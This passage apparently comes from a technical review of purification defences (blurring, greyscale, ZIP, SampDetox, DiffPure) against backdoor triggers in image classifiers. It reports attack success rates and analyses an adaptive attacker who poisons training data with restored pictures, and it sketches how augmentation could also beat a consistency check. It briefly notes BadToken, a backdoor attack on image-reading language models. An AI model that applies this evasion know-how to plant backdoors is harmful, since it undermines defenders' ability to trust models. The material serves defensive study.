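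The strength of the blur matters more for the blended trigger than for the patch. On Imagenette, the blended attack's ASR was 26.11% with 2-pixel squares, 8.35% with 4-pixel squares and 7.69% with 8-pixel squares, while clean accuracy fell from 84.05% to 81.42% and then 71.03%. The table above uses 2-pixel squares for the patch and 4-pixel squares for the blended picture. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't match the square size to it, but 4-pixel squares would have done well against both.

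Converting the picture to greyscale and letting the model restore the colours had almost no effect on the blended attack, which still had an ASR of 99.40%. The conversion keeps all the fine detail in brightness, so it should work much better against FTrojan's colour trigger than against Hammoud and Ghanem's trigger. These experiments didn't test any frequency triggers, so this prediction is based only on how the conversion and the triggers work.

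### Adding noise in two stages

Yang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *SampDetox*, measured how much random noise it takes to stop ten attacks on CIFAR-10, including LF, a low-frequency trigger, on a scale from 0 (no noise) to 1 (only noise). Inconspicuous triggers failed at noise levels below 0.18. In their examples, WaNet's slight warping failed at 0.072, but SIG, which overlays regular, wave-like stripes on the whole picture, failed only at 0.432.

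SampDetox therefore works in two stages. It first adds light noise to the whole picture and restores it with a diffusion model, which should remove the faint triggers. It then compares the restored picture with the original, adds heavy noise only where they differ most, and restores it again. This suits a visible patch. Stripes like SIG's or shading like FIBA's could make the whole picture suspicious, and heavy noise everywhere would destroy the content along with the trigger.

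Yang and colleagues prove that adding noise always brings the distributions of triggered and clean pictures closer together. The proof doesn't tell the defender how much noise is enough, but for a fixed added pattern p one can calculate this. If s is the strength of the noise relative to the picture, the total variation distance D between noisy triggered and noisy clean pictures satisfies

D ≤ 2Φ(‖p‖ / 2s) − 1

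where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ‖p‖ is the square root of the pattern's energy. Restoration can't raise D, because the model sees only the noisy picture. The limit therefore also applies to an attacker who trains on the results, though for SampDetox only after the first stage, since the second consults the original again.

FTrojan's typical pixel error on CIFAR-10 is 2.3, which gives ‖p‖ ≈ 127 over 3,072 pixel values. Noise of 23, ten times the trigger's strength in each pixel, still allows a D of 0.99, because a test designed for the known pattern can combine the evidence from all the pixels. To guarantee a D below 0.3, the noise would have to be about 165 on a scale of 0 to 255, which leaves little of the picture. Light noise can thus disable a faint trigger in an ordinary backdoored network without erasing it. Whether the trigger then disappears depends on the diffusion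 model, which may well remove a faint high-frequency pattern along with the noise.

### Tests by other groups

Developers of rival defences ran most of these tests, and each group's own method came out ahead. Sun and colleagues tested DiffPure on 500 images per dataset, using local triggers, which favour their own masking method. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure left an ASR of about 16%, compared with less than 1% for masking. DiffPure also changed facial expressions and features, which makes it unsuitable for face recognition.

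Yang and colleagues claim that earlier purification methods, including ZIP, handle only small triggers in specific regions. That is true of masking, but it doesn't fit ZIP's results on blended pictures.

*BadToken* (2025), which presents an attack on language models that accept images, reports that ZIP partly reduced the attack but did not eliminate it, and that patches in particular kept most of the features that set off the backdoor. By contrast, ZIP had good results against patches in ordinary classifiers. The models and triggers were different, and the attack's designers had no reason to tune the defence.

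Yu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) argue in *SemPurify* that diffusion restoration can still alter a picture's content. To limit this, they guide a text-to-image model with tags that describe what the picture shows. *Lite-BD* (2026) instead returns to a sequence of ordinary image transformations, as a lighter defence.

### An attacker who trains on restored pictures

Shi and colleagues also tested ZIP against an attacker who knows the defence. This attacker passes the triggered pictures through ZIP, with blurring and greyscale conversion together, and uses the results as poisoned training pictures. At test time the attacker adds the original trigger, and the defender applies one of several filters. The experiment apparently used CIFAR-10:

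| Filter at test time | Patch: clean accuracy | Patch: ASR | Blended: clean accuracy | Blended: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.36% | 24.00% | 85.42% | 21.83% |
| ShrinkPad | 69.32% | 10.34% | 75.10% | 11.71% |
| Blur only | 80.58% | 31.41% | 78.47% | 63.61% |
| ZIP, blur and greyscale | 58.01% | 79.89% | 75.79% | 75.21% |
| ZIP, blur | 82.39% | 18.47% | 81.63% | 28.83% |
| ZIP, greyscale | 63.26% | 73.52% | 73.80% | 40.71% |

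When the defender uses the version of ZIP that the attacker trained on, the ASR is 75 to 80%, compared with 6 to 8% for an unprepared attacker. Shi and colleagues conclude that the defender can mitigate the attack by switching to either blurring or greyscale alone. Their figures support this for blurring, but with greyscale alone the patch still works 73.52% of the time.

Clean accuracy in the patch test was only 58.01%, which suggests that the network may have learned traces of the filter as well as the trigger. The same shortcut is possible with JPEG. The greyscale step seems to be the source, since clean accuracy is normal with ZIP's blurring alone. When Li and colleagues made FTrojan survive compression, they guarded against such a shortcut by encoding clean pictures with settings taken from poisoned ones.

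The shortcut can't explain all of the ASR. With ten equal classes, a model that is 58.01% accurate on restored clean pictures gives the target label to at most 52% of them, even if all its errors are the target label. At least 28 points of the patch's ASR must therefore come from the trigger. For the blended picture, the same calculation gives at least 41 points. ZIP had removed almost all of the unprepared attack's effect but left enough of the trigger for a network to learn.

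This attacker was also weak. Without a filter, the backdoor works less than a quarter of the time, presumably because the training set contained no intact triggers. Augmentation like Hammoud and Ghanem's, which mixes intact and filtered copies, would probably fix this and could cover several versions of ZIP at once. Do and colleagues propose classifying each picture with and without the filter and rejecting it if the labels differ. The augmentation would also get around this check, because the backdoor would produce the target label both times.

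Sun and colleagues report no test of masking against an attacker who has prepared for it. Such a test is hardly needed for triggers that cover the whole image, because those attacks already get through without preparation.

### What randomness costs the attacker

ZIP starts each restoration from fresh noise, so the attacker's training copies never exactly match the defender's output. The prepared attack still succeeded at least 75% of the time. Fresh noise didn't prevent the network from learning what the restorations had in common, just as random positions didn't protect ShrinkPad. The evidence is one experiment with two triggers, neither a frequency trigger. It doesn't show how much better the attack would have done against a fixed restoration.

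Randomness is thought to work better as a defence against adversarial examples than against backdoors. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes the failure of earlier attacks on diffusion purification partly to randomness, unstable gradients and high memory use, and then reports a successful attack. Gradients and memory do not hinder backdoor training, because the attacker only has to run the restoration and save the image.

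Doing so takes a modest amount of computation. Sun and colleagues tested DiffPure on only 500 pictures per dataset because restoration was so slow, but 500 poisoned pictures make up 1% of CIFAR-10, enough for a nearly perfect backdoor when no filter is used. Making several random versions of each picture would multiply the work by the number of versions. The attacker does this work only once, while the defender has to restore every picture the classifier receives.

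Shi and colleagues made ZIP 33 times faster by tiling many small pictures into one large one and restoring them together, and 39 times faster by restoring only pictures that a quick detector flags. They report that the faster ZIP takes less time than classification in some settings and is about three times faster than masking. Restoring only flagged pictures makes the defence depend on the detector, which may miss a frequency trigger. Tiling is just as useful to an attacker preparing training copies.
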